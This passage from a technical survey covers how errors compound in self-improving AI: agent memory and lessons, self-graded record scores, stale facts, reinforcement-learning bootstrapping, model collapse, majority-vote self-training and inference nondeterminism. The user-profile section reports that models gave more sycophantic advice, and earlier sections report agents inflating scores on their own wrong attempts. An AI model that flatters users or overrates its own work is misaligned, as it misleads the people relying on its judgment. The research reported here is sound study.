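| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2 |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones visible | 50.0 |
| Add and delete lessons, but never rewrite them | 64.0 |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones hidden | 70.0 |
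| Keep the raw records and write no lessons | 76.6 |

Letting the model delete old lessons but not rewrite them raised accuracy by about 21 points. When the model could only add lessons, hiding the old ones from it raised accuracy by 20 points, so an imperfect early lesson affects later ones even when it isn't rewritten. Even without rewriting or the influence of old lessons, the lessons were less useful than the solutions they came from.

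Zhang and colleagues found that the model sometimes combined runs from different kinds of puzzle into one lesson. It also dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied. In ALFWorld, for example, lessons about moving objects misled the agent on tasks where it had to clean the object first. When all the examples were alike, the lessons fitted those examples but failed on slight variations.

Stronger agents with full control over their memory also declined from their best scores. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory, peaked at 80% and ended at 68%. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 40% without memory, peaked at 58% and ended at 48%. Some decline from a peak is normal, because the peak is the highest of many noisy scores. Compared with having no memory, GPT-5.5 ended up ten points worse and Claude Sonnet 5 eight points better.

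### Scores an agent gives itself

Some memory systems store a score with each record and favour records with high scores. Without an answer key, the score usually comes from the agent itself or a similar model. Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026) found in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* that wrong attempts tended to receive inflated scores. The most overrated mistakes then had the most influence on later tasks, which the researchers call the Echo Gap.

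Suppose the chance of retrieving a record is proportional to $e^{Q/T}$, where $Q$ is its score and a smaller $T$ favours high scores more strongly. The store contains $R$ correct records with a score of 1 and $W$ wrong ones that should score 0 but instead score $b$. Inflation then multiplies the share of retrievals that return a wrong record by

$$A = \frac{e^{b/T}\,(W + R\,e^{1/T})}{W e^{b/T} + R\,e^{1/T}} \le e^{b/T}.$$

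With 80 correct records, 20 wrong ones, $b = 0.8$ and $T = 0.5$, the share of retrieved records that are wrong rises from 3.3% to 14.4%. Inflated scores can do harm even when the software retrieves records by similarity alone, because an agent may trust a record more when it sees a high score next to it.

Regrading the records with a stronger model did not solve the problem. Stronger graders were more accurate, but their mistakes still correlated with those in the original grades. To be useful, a check has to make its mistakes on different cases from the agent. For the misread timeout, a run against the real service would be such a check.

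In this case, inflated grades reduced the benefit of memory but did not make it harmful. On BIRD, a benchmark in which models turn questions into database queries, an agent scored 52.4% without memory and 54.0% with memory it had graded itself. Lowering the inflated grades, without using the correct answers, raised the score to 56.9%.

### Lessons drawn from bad luck

An agent can correctly judge that a task failed and still store a bad lesson, because good decisions sometimes fail by chance. If a tool has worked in 270 of 300 runs, one more failure lowers its success rate only from 90% to 89.7%. A lesson to avoid the tool would be wrong if the alternative works 60% of the time.

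Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, tested whether a lesson drawn from an unlucky failure can mislead a model on later runs. The experiment used 256 invented tasks, each with two tools. The better tool had succeeded in 80–93% of past runs and the worse one in 50–70%. After reading about a run in which the better tool had failed by chance, a model wrote a lesson. A fresh session of the same model then saw the full statistics, the latest result and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run. Across 11 models, the fresh sessions chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time. They chose it 0.4% of the time when they saw an irrelevant note instead of the lesson, or a lesson written after a success.

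The lesson had this effect only when combined with the reported failure. After a reported success of the better tool, the same lesson led models to choose the worse tool in only 0.2% of cases. The effect was about four times as large when the statistics came without a statement that failures were independent. Without that statement, the failure could reasonably suggest that the better tool was currently broken, so not every choice of the worse tool was a clear error.

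Six models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi K3, showed the effect clearly. For the three Claude and two GPT models, Nakayashiki ruled out an effect of 10 percentage points or more. Lucky successes with the worse tool had almost no corresponding effect.

The rate depended on the instructions for writing lessons. Under the standard instructions, taken from a system called ReasoningBank, the model writes recovery procedures after a failure. Adding a reminder to judge the decision by what the agent knew beforehand lowered the rate from 11.6% to 7.5%. Using the same instructions after successes and failures, and allowing the model to answer that nothing needed to change, lowered it to 3.1%.

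The study covers one lesson and one choice, so it doesn't measure how such errors build up. They could be hard to correct, because an agent that avoids the better tool collects no new evidence that the tool works.

### Facts that have changed

A record that was correct when the agent wrote it can become wrong later. In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) simulated streams of 160 tasks in which the right tool for a given type of task changed without notice. After a full reversal, an agent that kept every record succeeded on 21.0% of tasks, compared with 30.9% for one without memory. An agent using their method, TEPA, which withdraws records that new results contradict, succeeded on 95.0%.

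They give a condition for memory to become worse than none. Let $\xi$ be the chance that the software retrieves an outdated record, $\eta$ the chance that the agent then follows it, and $b$ the gain in success from records that are still correct. Memory does net harm when

$$\xi\,\eta > b.$$

In these simulations, fixed programs chose the actions, not a language model. The results therefore show what happens if an agent follows its records, but not how often real agents follow them. *Experience Rot* (2026) also reports that the estimated harm from outdated experience differed between hand-written histories and an agent's own history.

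TEPA counts how often later results support or contradict a record. After $s$ confirmations and $f$ contradictions, it estimates the chance that the record is still valid as $(s+1)/(s+f+2)$ and withdraws the record if this falls below 0.3. Under that rule alone, a record with 20 confirmations would be withdrawn only after 49 contradictions, so an outdated fact could stay in use for a long time. A separate rule therefore uses only recent results and can withdraw a record after a few contradictions.

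In another simulation, where users' preferences reversed, an agent that kept every record succeeded 13.8% of the time, compared with 83.7% for an agent without memory. A version of TEPA avoided this harm by maintaining its memory carefully, but over the whole stream it did no better than an agent without memory.

Replacing the old value works well for facts that someone states directly. On a benchmark of such updates, with a real language model answering, overwriting and TEPA both scored 89.0%, compared with 58.3% for keeping everything. This is consistent with the harm that rewriting did to lessons. Changing a stored timeout from 30 to 60 replaces one exact value, while revising a lesson makes a model rephrase text whose supporting evidence it may no longer have.

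Memory systems in use don't always replace old values. *StaleBench* (2026) tested one release of a memory library that turned 329 statements into 857 memories. In 94.7% of cases, the text it retrieved contained both the current value and an outdated one. Adding a simple program to merge the entries raised accuracy by 18.0 points for one release and 36.7 for another. According to *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), agents that see both values sometimes average them, ask the user or choose the old one.

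Overwriting can't help if nobody reports the change. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026) points out that the agent then has to check the live environment when it reads the memory, and decide whether the check is worthwhile. Agents differ in how well they do this. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) changed a quarter of the available commands during its tests. Persistent memory reduced Qwen 3.6 27B's use of outdated commands from 3.67 to 2.05 per task, but raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 2.38 to 2.76.

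### Profiles of users

Assistants also store what they learn about their users. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of conversations between 38 students and a chatbot, averaging 90 requests per student. They had a model condense each student's conversations into a profile. Five models then gave advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from online posts in which readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The researchers counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't suggest the user had done anything wrong.

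| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with a profile | Change with full conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +45 points | +12 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +33 points | +2 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +16 points | +4 points |

GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which may have caused much of the increase, since the full conversations contained more information about the user but had a much smaller effect. The experiment covers only one pass of the loop, so it didn't test whether an agreeable answer could encourage a user to say more that ends up in the profile.

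### Designs that weaken the loop

Checking outcomes before storage reduces bad entries, but how well this works depends on the quality of the check. Wang and colleagues found that the success rate of an agent with stored rules on WebShop rose from 38.7% to 46.0% when GPT-5.5 screened each new rule. With the same model, unscreened raw records had led to a 50.7% success rate.

Deleting records can remove errors that get past this check. Xiong and colleagues deleted records that had repeatedly led to poor results. When they used the answer key to evaluate results, accuracy rose from 63.3% to 67.7% for the network agent and from 38.9% to 42.7% for the hospital agent. When they used a language model instead, the network agent's accuracy fell from 60.7% to 53.1%, because poor evaluations also lead to the deletion of useful records.

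Expiry doesn't need a judge to decide which records to delete. Deleting records that the agent had hardly used for some time shrank the stores by roughly 60–85% and usually lowered accuracy by less than two points. However, this leaves outdated records in the store if the agent still uses them. Age alone is also a poor guide to whether a fact is still true. In the benchmark of direct updates, favouring recent entries scored 51.0%, compared with 58.3% for keeping everything.

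Provenance means recording where each memory came from, so that if a configuration file changes, the software can find the notes that depend on it. In *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026), a system that followed such links scored 75.1 out of 100 at identifying the effects of a change three or more steps away, compared with 17.9 when it did not pass changes along the links. Building the links is a separate problem, and *PACMI* (2026) tests a similar method with the links already supplied. The links also help only if the agent uses them. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) gave agents a limited number of checks and made every correction available through a link, so an agent could miss a correction only by using its checks on something else.

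Wang and colleagues' own design, Anti-Persistence, stores only raw records and results. For each task, the software either shows the agent relevant records or has a model turn them into patterns to imitate, a plan or a list of warnings. It then discards this guidance after the task. To choose among these four options, it looks up as many as ten similar earlier tasks and normally picks the option with the highest value of

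$$\hat r + 0.5\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}}.$$

Here $\hat r$ is the option's average result on those tasks, $N$ is the number of tasks and $n$ is how many of them used the option. The second term gives rarely used options another chance.

Anti-Persistence averaged 59.9% across the nine combinations of model and benchmark, compared with 53.5% for raw records. Storing the guidance instead of discarding it lowered Llama-4-Scout's success in ALFWorld from 54.7% to 26.7%, but Qwen3-Coder-Next's only from 96.0% to 92.7%. Even adding rules that GPT-5.5 had screened lowered Qwen's success on WebShop from 56.0% to 44.0%.

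In the formula for error reproduction, the design sets $\eta$ to zero because no rule enters the store. Errors can still return through the raw records, which include runs where the agent followed bad temporary guidance. To block that route too, a developer would have to record which guidance each run used and exclude the affected runs from retrieval.

### Where memory clearly helps

Memory improves reliability most clearly when similar tasks recur, the environment stays the same and something outside the model determines whether an attempt succeeded. ALFWorld meets all three conditions. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini's success rate there rose from 54% to 90% with raw records in the context, and Claude Haiku 4.5's rose from 79% to 92%. Wang and colleagues raised Gemma-4's success rate from 72.7% to 96.0% with records of the model's own practice runs.

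The gains were smaller in AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps. Raw records raised GPT-5.4-mini's success rate from 52% to 59%, but Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 68% to 66%. Many of the rule-writing methods that Zhang and colleagues tested did better than an agent without memory but no better than one that simply reread its raw records, so a team adding memory to an agent should compare it with both.

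## Training a model on its own predictions

Training changes a model's weights, whereas saving notes does not. In some methods, the model produces its own training targets, which may be estimates of future reward, generated text or its most common answers. An error in these targets then affects the model that produces the next ones.

### Learning one estimate from another

In reinforcement learning, the value of a state is the total reward an agent can expect from that point on. A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. An agent could learn values by finishing each run and adding up the rewards, but many methods update an estimate after every step. When the agent moves from state $s$ to $s'$ and receives reward $r$, temporal-difference learning changes the estimate $v(s)$ by

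$$v(s) \leftarrow v(s) + \alpha\,\big[r + \gamma v(s') - v(s)\big],$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. Bootstrapping means that the target, $r + \gamma v(s')$, contains another of the model's own estimates. If $v(s')$ is too high by 1, the target is too high by only $\gamma$. The loop therefore has a gain below 1, and errors fade if the model stores a separate number for each state and keeps updating all of them.

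A neural network computes all its values from shared weights, so changing one value also changes others. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) explains the danger with an example from Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997). The example has two states. The first always leads to the second, which usually leads back to itself. All rewards are 0, so both true values are 0. The model has a single weight $w$ and estimates the two values as $w$ and $2w$, which are both correct at $w = 0$.

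An update on the first state moves its value $w$ towards $\gamma \cdot 2w$:

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha(2\gamma w - w) = \big(1 + \alpha(2\gamma - 1)\big)\,w.$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, each update multiplies $w$ by 1.08. If $w$ starts at 1, it reaches about 2,200 after 100 updates. The estimate never reaches its target, because raising the first value by 1 raises the second by 2.

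When the second state leads back to itself, an update on it multiplies $w$ by 0.96, while an update on the first state multiplies $w$ by 1.08. With one update on each, $w$ still grows, since $1.08 \times 0.96$ is about 1.04. With two updates on the second state for each one on the first, $w$ shrinks, since $1.08 \times 0.96^2$ is about 0.995. An agent that learns from its own runs visits the second state several times per run, so $w$ shrinks to zero. In off-policy training, the data come from behaviour other than the behaviour the agent is evaluating, as when it reuses old records. The second state may then appear too rarely to stop $w$ from growing.

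The divergence in this example needs function approximation (the shared weight), bootstrapping and off-policy data, a combination that Sutton and Barto call the deadly triad. If each state had its own value instead of sharing a weight, updates would bring the first state's value to 0.9 times the second's and stop there. If the target were the observed total reward of 0 instead of a bootstrapped estimate, each update on the first state would multiply $w$ by 0.9. If the data were on-policy, the second state would get enough updates to prevent the divergence. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), on-policy learning is guaranteed to converge when values depend linearly on the weights. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that two of the three ingredients may be enough to cause instability in other cases.

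### Why the maximum is too high

Q-learning estimates $q(s,a)$, the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and trains it towards $r + \gamma \max_{a'} q(s',a')$. A second problem is that the maximum tends to be too high, even when each estimate is right on average. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. At least one is too high three-quarters of the time, so the maximum averages 0.5.

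*QSIM* (2026) derives an upper limit of $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln M}$ on this bias for $M$ equally good actions with normally distributed errors of standard deviation $\sigma$. With ten actions, the limit is $2.15\sigma$ and the actual bias is about $1.54\sigma$.

Bootstrapping passes the bias back to earlier states. If every update adds a bias $b$ and inherits $\gamma$ times the existing bias, the overestimate settles at $b/(1-\gamma)$, or $100b$ for $\gamma = 0.99$. Underestimates spread less easily because taking the maximum tends to exclude them. *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning* (Lee, 2026) derives a tighter bound for negative errors than for positive ones, but notes that a difference between two upper bounds need not appear in every run.

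### Delaying and weakening the feedback

A target network is a frozen copy of the model, refreshed only occasionally, that computes the targets. *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that freezing the copy stops predictions and targets from moving together. In the two-state example, a frozen copy with weight $\bar w$ gives a fixed target of $1.8\bar w$, which $w$ approaches. If the program refreshes the copy every 100 updates, those updates multiply $w$ by 1.8 instead of 2,200. The weight still diverges, but much more slowly.

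Double Q-learning reduces the overestimation by choosing the best action with one set of estimates and taking its value from another. In the example with two worthless actions, the second set's estimate for the chosen action averages 0 if its errors are independent of those in the first set. In deep Q-learning, the second set usually comes from the target network, an older copy of the same model, so the two sets share some errors and some bias remains.

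Multi-step returns add up $n$ observed rewards before using an estimate, which lowers the gain from $\gamma$ to $\gamma^n$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $n = 10$, the gain is 0.90, and a bias of $b$ per update would build up to about $10b$ instead of $100b$. However, sums of more rewards vary more from run to run. They also reflect what the agent did when it collected the data, which may be worse than what it would do now.

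Van Hasselt and colleagues tested these methods on 57 Atari games, with 336 settings and three runs of each. No true value could exceed 100, so they counted how often estimates did. This happened in 61% of runs with ordinary Q-learning, 33% with a version that corrected the overestimation but computed values with the network being trained, and about 10% with double Q-learning and a target network. Using ten steps instead of one lowered the rate for ordinary Q-learning from 94% to 21%.

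No run diverged without limit. Estimates often rose above a million and then fell back below 100, though runs with unrealistic values tended to play worse. The two-state example therefore explains well how instability starts, but it predicts poorly how instability ends in a network with many weights. Larger networks produced unrealistic values more often under ordinary Q-learning, yet the best-performing runs used larger networks.

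### Shortening the chain of estimates

Even a stable loop can build up errors over a long task, because the value at the start depends on a chain of later estimates. According to *Offline RL with Hierarchical Action Chunking* (2026), the error grows at most in proportion to the number of links in that chain, as in a loop with a gain of 1.

*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) tested how errors build up when a model trains on its own predictions, using an artificial combination lock. The agent must choose the right one of two actions in each of up to 4,096 states, and any mistake sends it back to the start. The paper compared one-step Q-learning with a 64-step version, which needs 1/64 as many links in the chain of predictions. Both had similar errors relative to their own training targets, but the one-step version had much larger errors relative to the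 true values. Training error can therefore be low even when the learned values are far from the true ones, because the targets are wrong too. Larger networks and lower learning rates helped little or not at all.

They then trained simulated robots on up to a billion recorded steps, about 1,000 times the usual amount. Four standard methods often stopped improving well below full success, and all four failed on the hardest task, moving eight cubes. Multi-step returns helped on many tasks. Only a method called SHARSA, which also splits the policy into choosing subgoals and reaching them, made meaningful progress on all four tasks, though it didn't master them all. But *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies cases in which shortening the horizon removes information needed to find the best policy.

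Multi-step returns shorten the chain only by a constant factor. Park, Oberai and colleagues (2025), in *Transitive RL*, instead join two shorter routes into a longer one. If reaching a goal in $d$ steps has the value $\gamma^d$, then the value of a route from $s$ to $g$ through $w$ is

$$V(s,g) = V(s,w)\,V(w,g).$$

Repeated halving reduces a 512-step route to single steps in nine levels. But choosing the best midpoint $w$ from many noisy estimates brings back the overestimation, so the method limits the choice to midpoints on recorded routes and softens the maximum.

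*Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) fixes the midpoint and trains the short segments before the long ones that depend on them. A separate training term joins parts of different recorded routes to find shorter ones. Reversing the training order meant training long segments on estimates that were not yet accurate, and success on a giant maze fell from 93% to 18%. The method averaged 64% on five long tasks, compared with 55% for SHARSA and 45% for Transitive RL, but SHARSA did better on both cube tasks. The multiplication rule also generally fails when the outcomes of actions are random.

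### Replacing data or adding to them

A generative model can also learn from text or images that an earlier model produced. Shumailov and colleagues tested this in a 2023 preprint and a 2024 article in *Nature*, training each new model on samples from the previous one and keeping the amount of data constant. Rare content disappeared first, and later models produced a narrower and less accurate range of outputs, a decline known as model collapse.

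Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argue that the result depends on discarding the old data. Their simplest case is linear regression with true weights $w^*$ and the same inputs in every generation. The first model fits real outputs, which contain random noise. Each later model fits outputs that its predecessor generated with fresh noise. Let $z_n$ be the error in the fitted weights caused by the noise of generation $n$.

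If new data replace the old, each model copies its predecessor and adds its own error:

$$\hat w_n = \hat w_{n-1} + z_n, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \hat w_n - w^* = z_1 + z_2 + \dots + z_n.$$

The errors are independent, so their variances add. If the first model's expected squared error is $V$, the $n$th model's is $nV$.

If the data accumulate, the $n$th model fits $n$ batches of equal size, and its weights are the average of the fits to the separate batches. The first $n-1$ batches have the average fit $\hat w_{n-1}$, and the newest has the fit $\hat w_{n-1} + z_n$. Therefore

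$$\hat w_n = \frac{(n-1)\,\hat w_{n-1} + \hat w_{n-1} + z_n}{n} = \hat w_{n-1} + \frac{z_n}{n}.$$

The expected squared error is now $V(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + \dots + 1/n^2)$, which never exceeds $V\pi^2/6$, or about $1.64V$. Both loops have a gain of 1, so neither corrects an old error, but in the second loop each new error is smaller than the last. The table includes a third case, in which the data set grows at the same rate but comes entirely from the latest model.

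| Generation | Data replaced | Replaced by a growing synthetic set | Real data kept, synthetic data added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $V$ | $V$ | $V$ |
| 10 | $10V$ | about $2.9V$ | $1.55V$ |
| 100 | $100V$ | about $5.2V$ | $1.63V$ |

Keeping the error bounded is only a modest achievement, because the synthetic batches used up data and computation and left the model slightly worse than the first. A hundred batches of real data would have reduced the error to about $V/100$. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) similarly reports that adding more training data eventually stops helping if a fixed share of it is synthetic and of low quality.

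Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same contrast in language models with 9 to 125 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. Replacing the data raised the prediction error in every generation, while accumulating data kept it level or lowered it. When the set grew but was fully synthetic, the models still got worse, though more slowly. In a model that generated faces, accumulating data greatly slowed the decline, but the error still rose and details such as glasses disappeared.

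### What filtering preserves

In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) compare model collapse to the way languages change as each generation of speakers learns from the last. They ran ten generations of training with two older 7-billion-parameter models, LLaMA-2 and Mistral. In each generation, a model wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers fine-tuned the original base model on them. Only the text passed from one generation to the next, so any decline came from the data.

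They measured compositionality, the degree to which sentences with similar meanings have similar structures. They also tested what happened when they kept 70% of the passages, chosen either at random or by a larger model. The larger model scored how well each passage supported question answering, logical consistency and summarising. These are the scores for LLaMA-2:

| Passages kept | At the start | After 3 generations | After 10 generations |
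|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Random 70% | 0.41 | not stated | 0.33 |
| Best 70% | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.48 |

Without filtering, the score rose before it fell, so a developer who stopped testing after three generations would have seen an improvement. The score also rose and then fell when the first texts were artificially regular, which suggests the early gain did not come only from cleaning up irregular text.

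After ten generations, the rarest quarter of constructions had kept 32% of their original diversity, compared with 88% for the most common quarter. Irregular English verb forms declined by 43%, as when "wrung" was replaced by "wringed". Filtering by quality limited this decline to 15%.

Guo and colleagues interpret the filter as a substitute for the pressure on human speakers to be understood. The experiment doesn't rule out a simpler explanation, that the filter worked by removing badly written passages. Selecting text by its usefulness for other tasks helped, while discarding it at random did not. A judge from another model family gave a similar result, so the benefit did not depend on the judge favouring text from its own family.

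### Training on the majority answer

A model can also label its own training problems. The program samples several answers to each problem, treats the most common one as correct, and rewards the samples that match it. This can work without an answer key, but the labels contain the model's errors, as do the scores that agents give their own memories.

If a model's most likely answer is wrong, taking more samples makes that answer more likely to win the vote, as with voting at every step of a task. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish this error from an unrepresentative vote, which more samples make less likely.

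*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) shows that, for a single problem, rewarding a model's most likely answer drives that answer's probability to 1, whether it is right or wrong. If the problem has two possible answers, a model that starts out right less than half the time ends up always wrong. The most common answer is wrong much more often on hard problems, according to *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026). *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) cites experiments in which accuracy improved at first and then collapsed as the model learned to exploit its own labels.

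This account doesn't explain why such training sometimes corrects a wrong majority. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) point out in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that a training step combines the gradients from many problems. In batches of 64 to 128, a problem's own gradient caused less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. They examined 76 problems with wrong majority answers in the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base. To a first approximation, the combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

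When the gradients from $B$ problems are summed, their useful parts point in a shared direction and grow in proportion to $B$. Unrelated errors partly cancel and grow only as $\sqrt{B}$, so their size relative to the useful part falls as $1/\sqrt{B}$. Errors that share a direction grow as fast as the useful part, so a larger batch doesn't reduce their relative size.

Wilson and colleagues tested this by corrupting correct labels in two ways and measuring the cosine between the expected update and the update from correct labels. A cosine of 1 means the two updates point in the same direction. When they flipped about 20% of the labels at random, the estimated cosine was 1.01, within the margin of error of 1. When they flipped the same share using a rule based on response length, it fell to 0.29. When the rule flipped 31% of the labels, the update pointed slightly away from the correct one.

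Training on votes still improved accuracy less than training on correct answers. After 20 steps, the accuracy of a single answer on 500 mathematics problems had risen by 23.7 percentage points with votes and 26.2 with correct answers. The accuracy of the majority answer from 64 attempts had risen by only 2.6 points with votes, compared with 9.9 with correct answers. Training on votes had mainly taught the model to give its earlier majority answer on the first attempt.

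The experiment was short and followed one model, from a family that can improve even when rewards are unrelated to correctness. The errors from successive steps also shared a slight common direction, so they built up a little faster than independent errors would. The two accounts apply most clearly to different situations. Errors can cancel across a large batch of fresh, varied problems, while wrong majority answers have time to become fixed when a model trains repeatedly on the same few problems.

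A misconception that affects many problems persists in both cases, and the votes alone can't reveal it, because a confident majority looks the same whether it is right or wrong. Wang and colleagues weaken the updates from problems with divided votes, which reduces the damage from unlucky samples but doesn't correct answers that the model wrongly favours. An outside check can correct them. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* gives more weight to answers that an external tool confirms, so a correct minority answer can become the label. A learned judge is a weaker safeguard if it prefers a certain kind of response on every problem. In tests by Wilson and colleagues, updates based on such a judge had a cosine of 0.982 with the correct updates, slightly below the 0.997 for plain majority votes.

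## How far behaviour can be predicted from run to run

A language model with fixed weights can respond differently to the same prompt. Most services pick tokens partly at random, but the text can vary even under greedy decoding. How much this matters depends on what a developer needs to predict. Reproducing the exact text requires controlling the hardware and software that run the model. The outcome of a single run is nearly certain on some tasks and close to 50/50 on others. The failure rate over many similar tasks is much more predictable, and the most common kind of failure can be too.

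### How rounding changes a word

Computers round numbers to fit a fixed number of bits, so the order of additions can affect the result. BF16, a 16-bit format that many language models use, has no number between 1 and about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 and 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

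A GPU, the chip that does most of a model's arithmetic, splits long sums into parts. The split can depend on the type of GPU, how many GPUs share the work, and the batch size, which is the number of requests they process together. In September 2025, the company Thinking Machines Lab argued that varying batch size is the main reason model services give inconsistent results. According to Willison (2025), the batch size changes with the server's load, which users can neither see nor control.

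The company's remedy was a set of batch-invariant kernels, small GPU programs that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) reports that 1,000 identical runs produced 80 different outputs before the change and a single output after it. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that the kernels make matrix multiplication about 20% slower and that results can still differ between types of GPU.

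Most rounding differences never reach the text. The model gives each token a score, called a logit, and greedy decoding picks the highest. Suppose token $a$ leads token $b$, and rounding changes their logits $z_a$ and $z_b$ by $\delta_a$ and $\delta_b$. Then $b$ overtakes $a$ only if

$$\delta_b - \delta_a > z_a - z_b.$$

*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compares the outputs of the same models run in BF16 and in FP16, a more precise 16-bit format. In TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, switching formats typically moved a logit by 0.026. Where two outputs first differed, the median gap between the top two tokens was about 0.00001, and about half were exact ties in BF16. At matched positions in outputs that agreed, the median gap was 5.9. Rounding errors inside the network were about equally large in both groups, so whether an output changed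 depended on whether its top tokens were nearly tied.

Once one token differs, the two runs have different contexts and may never converge again. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one run produced "know" with a probability of 49.75%, while another produced "have", which had a probability of 46.65% against 46.64% for "know".

### Different words and different answers

Du and colleagues found that 49–100% of outputs differed between the two formats across six models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. The conclusions differed less often. On school mathematics problems, TinyLlama wrote identical text for 41% of the problems but reached the same final answer on 58%. On programming tasks, Qwen2.5-3B wrote identical text for only 26.2%, but its programs had the same pass-or-fail result on 97.6%.

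Average accuracy can hide changes in which problems a model solves. On 100 mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-3B solved 27 in BF16 and 28 in FP16, but it solved nine only in BF16 and ten only in FP16, so the result depended on the format for 19 problems. Llama-3.2-3B solved 66% of the problems, and only 2% of its results changed. A small change can probably reverse more results when a model often comes close to an answer but doesn't reliably reach it.

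Long reasoning gives more opportunities for a near-tie between candidate tokens. Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9.2 percentage points in BF16, or about three of the 30 problems. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was 1.0 point. The length of an AIME response had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens.

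Running the calculations in FP32, a 32-bit format, removed nearly all of this variation. The researchers' LayerCast method keeps the weights in BF16 to save memory and converts them to FP32 for each calculation. Du and colleagues instead recalculated only the final logits in FP32, when the two leading tokens were almost tied. This raised the share of identical mathematics outputs from 41% to 63% and added less than 4% to the running time, but the benefit disappeared at batch sizes of eight or more.

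### A loop that feeds back an average

Ordinary generation turns a small numerical difference into either no change or a different word. Some newer methods, such as Soft Thinking, skip this step and feed back an average of the possible next tokens. Jones studied a simplified version of this loop. The prompt stays fixed, and a single vector $x$ follows it. The model computes a probability $p_i$ for every token, and the next $x$ is the average of the tokens' embeddings $e_i$, the vectors that represent them at the input:

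$$F(x) = \sum_i p_i\,e_i, \qquad p_i \propto e^{z_i/T},$$

where $T$ is the temperature.

In models that use the same vectors for input and output, the logit of token $i$ is $e_i \cdot h$, where $h$ is the final hidden state. A small change $dh$ changes $p_i$ by $p_i\,(e_i - \bar e)\cdot dh/T$, where $\bar e$ is the average embedding. Adding up the effects on $F$ gives the covariance matrix $\Sigma_p$ of the embeddings, divided by $T$. The derivative of the whole loop is therefore

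$$DF = \frac{1}{T}\,\Sigma_p\,J,$$

where $J$ is the network's Jacobian, which describes how $h$ responds to $x$.

With only two possible tokens, $\Sigma_p/T$ is proportional to $p(1-p)/T$. If their logits differ by 1, this factor is about 0.0005 at a temperature of 0.1, 0.2 at 1, and 0.025 at 10. It is small at low temperatures because one token has nearly all the probability, and at high temperatures because the probabilities barely depend on the logits. Jones accordingly found chaos at intermediate temperatures, between about 0.6 and 1.9 in four long scans. If the logits are exactly tied, the factor is instead $1/(4T)$, which keeps growing as the temperature falls.

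Changing the temperature or shifting the hidden states by a fixed vector moved the loops between repeating text and chaos. Jones ran 192 chaotic and 192 periodic loops of a small model twice in 64-bit arithmetic, changing only the batch layout. The text changed in 173 of the chaotic loops but only seven of the periodic ones. Repeated runs with the same layout were identical to the last bit. In BF16, the precision that models commonly use, the states of nearly all loops separated within one or two steps, so being periodic gave little protection.

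This loop differs from ordinary generation, which feeds back whole tokens and keeps the earlier ones in a growing context. When Qwen2.5-7B solved 256 school mathematics problems with greedy reasoning, changing the batch size from 16 to 8 changed 2.3% of its answers. With Soft Thinking, which feeds back a probability-weighted average of token embeddings, the same change in batch size altered 21% of the answers, but the model was right on at most 30% of the problems, compared with 89% under greedy reasoning. When Soft Thinking fed back only the most probable token, 17.6% of the answers still changed, so the averaging may not have been the main cause.

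In three reasoning models, changing the batch layout altered 10–22% of answers under ordinary sampling. All of these changes occurred on problems where at least one run hit its token limit, and none of the 477 answers changed on problems that both runs finished. But the problems that both runs finished were probably easier, and 17% of one model's answers still changed in a smaller test with a higher limit.

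### Are language models chaotic?

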